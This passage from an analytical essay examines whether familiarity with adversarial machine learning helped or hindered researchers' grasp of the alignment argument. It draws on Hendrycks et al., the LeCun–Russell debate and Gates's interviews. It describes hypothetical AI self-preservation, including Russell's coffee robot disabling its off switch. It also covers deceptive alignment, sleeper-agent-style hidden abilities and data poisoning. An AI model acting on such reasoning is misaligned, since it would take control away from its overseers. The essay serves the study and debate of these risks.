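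Under alignment, they wrote that a system may not pursue its written objective, since it may break its task into smaller goals that come to direct its behaviour. They also listed self-preservation and the pursuit of power as unintended goals that might emerge.

The alignment section does treat one problem as a matter of robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted learned reward functions to be adversarially robust, because a system in training can exploit a reward model's errors. This was a sensible use of familiar research, and it came a year before Gao and colleagues measured reward model overoptimisation. But even a perfectly robust reward model would not stop a system from earning high rewards in training as a means to some other goal.

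Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect robustness research to deal with covert behaviour. They recommended inspecting models and testing detectors on hidden functions planted for that purpose. They also warned that after developers train a bad ability out of a model, it may be hard to tell whether the ability is gone or only hidden. This warning anticipated the result of *Sleeper Agents* by more than two years.

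A careful reader would therefore have found most of the alignment claim in this paper, but in separate places. The paper discusses the wrong goal under alignment and covert behaviour under monitoring. The argument for deceptive alignment depends on combining them: a system behaves well under monitoring because it has the wrong goal. The headings could have hidden the claim from someone who read only the subsection on adversaries, which covers none of this, but there is no evidence of how many people read the paper that way.

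Other researchers drew the boundary between safety and security differently. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined their subject as accidents caused by poor design, and treated security as a closely related field. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) contrasts this with the 2021 paper, which counts many security problems as safety problems. The 2024 paper also cites a writer from the security community who considers safety part of security. With so little agreement, one paper's headings can't show how the field understood the alignment claim.

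It is also risky to assume that a writer who doesn't mention the alignment claim doesn't know it. Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, reviewed new papers on adversarial examples from a major conference. She was concerned that altered images still fooled networks after being printed and photographed, since this might stop self-driving cars from recognising pedestrians. She didn't mention that a trained system might become an adversary, but this omission reflects the article's subject. She certainly knew the argument, because she co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the review and works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

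### Why LeCun and Rossi were not worried

In 2019, several leading AI researchers argued in public about whether a machine could come to resist people without any built-in desire to. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that many different goals give a system the same reasons to protect itself and gain resources. The debate began with "Don't Fear the Terminator", an opinion article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning.

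Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered with the example of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off before it returns. If it leaves the switch alone, it fetches the coffee 95 per cent of the time. If it disables the switch first, it always succeeds, so disabling the switch is the better plan. Russell emphasised that the robot needs "no hatred, no desire for power", and called his point a "simple mathematical observation", as quoted by the French site Parlons Futur.

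Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, accepted that it would be easy to build a coffee machine with the wrong values, but asked "why would we do this?" She considered alignment a research challenge and expected it to be part of designing intelligent machines. LeCun thought only "rather incompetent" developers would lack a way to add terms to the objective when a machine behaved badly.

LeCun's remedy works in the simple example. If the developers subtract 0.1 from the reward whenever the robot disables the switch, disabling it is worth 0.9 and leaving it alone is worth 0.95. But if the chance of someone switching the robot off rises to 20 per cent, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.8, and the robot disables it again. The developers can add a larger penalty only if they notice the problem in time and still control the robot.

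Pace, in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, thought LeCun was assuming that people would fix a flaw before anything exploited it. That is often true of ordinary software errors, but a powerful adversary may already be inside the system by the time anybody notices. Shah's reply listed several ways AI might turn out well, one of which was that patching each problem as it appears would be enough. Shah disliked that argument and wrote that he would be more worried if everyone sounded like LeCun.

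Rossi and LeCun doubted that people would build machines with bad objectives or fail to correct them. In making these objections, neither confused a misaligned system with an outside attacker or assumed that adversarial training would solve the problem. This fits the view that familiarity with adversaries made little difference, as does Yoshua Bengio's part in the exchange. Bengio, a co-author of the original GAN paper, was more sympathetic to Russell's argument than LeCun was. LeCun also knew GANs and adversarial examples well, so knowledge of them can't by itself explain why the two men disagreed.

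People's experience of what has worked for them may explain it better. One reader of the exchange suggested that this experience gives them strong opinions about whether a problem needs a theory in advance. Deep learning had advanced largely through experiments, with researchers fixing problems as they came up, and LeCun had defended that approach elsewhere. But Pace also thought LeCun's main objection was that nobody can usefully discuss how to make very capable AI safe before knowing how to build it. A later reviewer of the debate didn't think anyone had significantly changed their mind.

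The debate is good evidence of how a few prominent people argued in public, but they were not a random sample. Familiarity could also have had an effect that the debate doesn't reveal. If LeCun had associated adversaries only with attackers outside the system, he might have been slower to picture the robot as an adversary. The passages Pace quotes from him don't show this, but people don't usually explain why a possibility didn't occur to them.

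### Leaving GANs out of "adversarial machine learning"

The word "adversarial" might have confused fewer people if machine learning researchers had treated its meanings as unrelated. Kegelmeyer (2023) did so explicitly in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Categories, Concepts, and Current Landscape*, a set of slides for a US Department of Energy conference. He sorted the field into four main activities: corrupting a model's training data, altering inputs to avoid correct classification, extracting private information, and using machine learning against people, as with deepfakes. He excluded GANs and much of adversarial training from the field.

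His reason is clear from the rest of the talk. Kegelmeyer, who works at Sandia National Laboratories, wanted researchers to specify an adversary's goal, knowledge, abilities, costs and strategy. A discriminator that helps a developer train an image generator isn't an enemy, so there is little point in writing a threat model for it, but a criminal can still use the finished generator. Kegelmeyer described an attack in which malware in a hospital's computer system uses a GAN to add a fake cancer to a patient's scan.

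If security specialists routinely separated the two meanings, their work with attackers wouldn't have made them think of GANs when they heard about alignment, or the reverse. But the speaker would only need to exclude something from a category if other people kept including it. The slides could therefore support either the view that the word caused confusion or the view that experts could cope with it. They also date from March 2023, just after the period in question, and one speaker's categories don't establish a general practice.

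None of his first four categories covers a trained system that works against its own developers. The fifth, "other", is for new and unusual cases, but all his examples are attacks by outsiders. Someone who learned about adversaries only from these slides would not have learned about the alignment claim.

People can work on both adversarial machine learning and alignment and still be expert in only one. Although Nicholas Carlini had helped write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, he introduced himself in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, as a computer security person and "probably one of the least knowledgeable people about alignment in this room". He was surely being modest, but he presented his own field's history as a warning to them rather than as training in their subject.

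Dan Hendrycks, that paper's lead author, saw familiar adversaries as a way to bring more people into safety research. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, he warned that the alignment community would fail to grow if it excluded or sneered at researchers working on problems, "such as adversaries", that matter for both present and future systems. But a researcher recruited this way could do useful work on making classifiers robust without accepting, or even hearing, the claim that a trained system might deceive its developers.

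### What researchers said when asked

Interviews are better evidence than texts because an interviewer can ask people who would never have written about alignment. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. The interviewees are therefore far more representative of the field than the participants in the 2019 debate.

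*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* explains the two central questions, in which Gates described an argument and asked whether it seemed valid. The first was about the alignment problem, and the second was about instrumental incentives, which are the reasons a system might have to protect itself or gain resources. The combined answers served as a score for sympathy with arguments about AI risk. Neither question was about experience with adversaries.

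Five to six months after the interview, 51 per cent of researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. If a single conversation could have that effect, years of work in machine learning, where adversaries are familiar, had not settled the matter for many of them. But people may exaggerate such effects to be polite, and the figure doesn't show how their beliefs changed. Some may have come away thinking the argument was weaker than they had supposed.

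Gates also has answers from 55 researchers about whether they were interested in working on alignment, and 13 of them (24 per cent) were potentially interested. The share for the whole group is probably lower, since Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. This suggests that even sympathetic researchers did not think they already knew how to work on alignment.

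Comparing researchers who worked on adversaries with those who did not would address the question more directly, and the data on sympathy include each person's field. But the sample is small for this purpose. Suppose that ten of the 97 worked on adversaries, and that seven of the ten found the alignment argument valid, compared with half of the others. The difference would be 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 17, so chance could easily explain it. Even a clear difference would not show that studying adversaries makes people worry, because people who already worry about failures may be more likely to study adversaries.

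The only direct evidence that familiarity helped is Christiano's statement that he learned to see alignment as a security problem from someone at OpenAI. Rossi and LeCun explained their doubts themselves, but nobody asked them what part their experience of adversaries had played. Everything else is inference from how people classified problems and which examples they chose. On this evidence, familiar adversaries helped alignment researchers explain and refine their ideas, and had little visible effect on the best-known sceptics. They may have misled some of the wider field, but the evidence for this is mostly about how a paper or a set of slides might have misled a reader.

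The interviews may still contain better evidence. Gates published the first of them in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* in May 2022, and 83 researchers eventually agreed to share anonymous transcripts. Someone could count how many brought up GANs, adversarial examples or hackers when Gates described the alignment problem, and check whether those researchers had understood the argument or replaced it with one they already knew.
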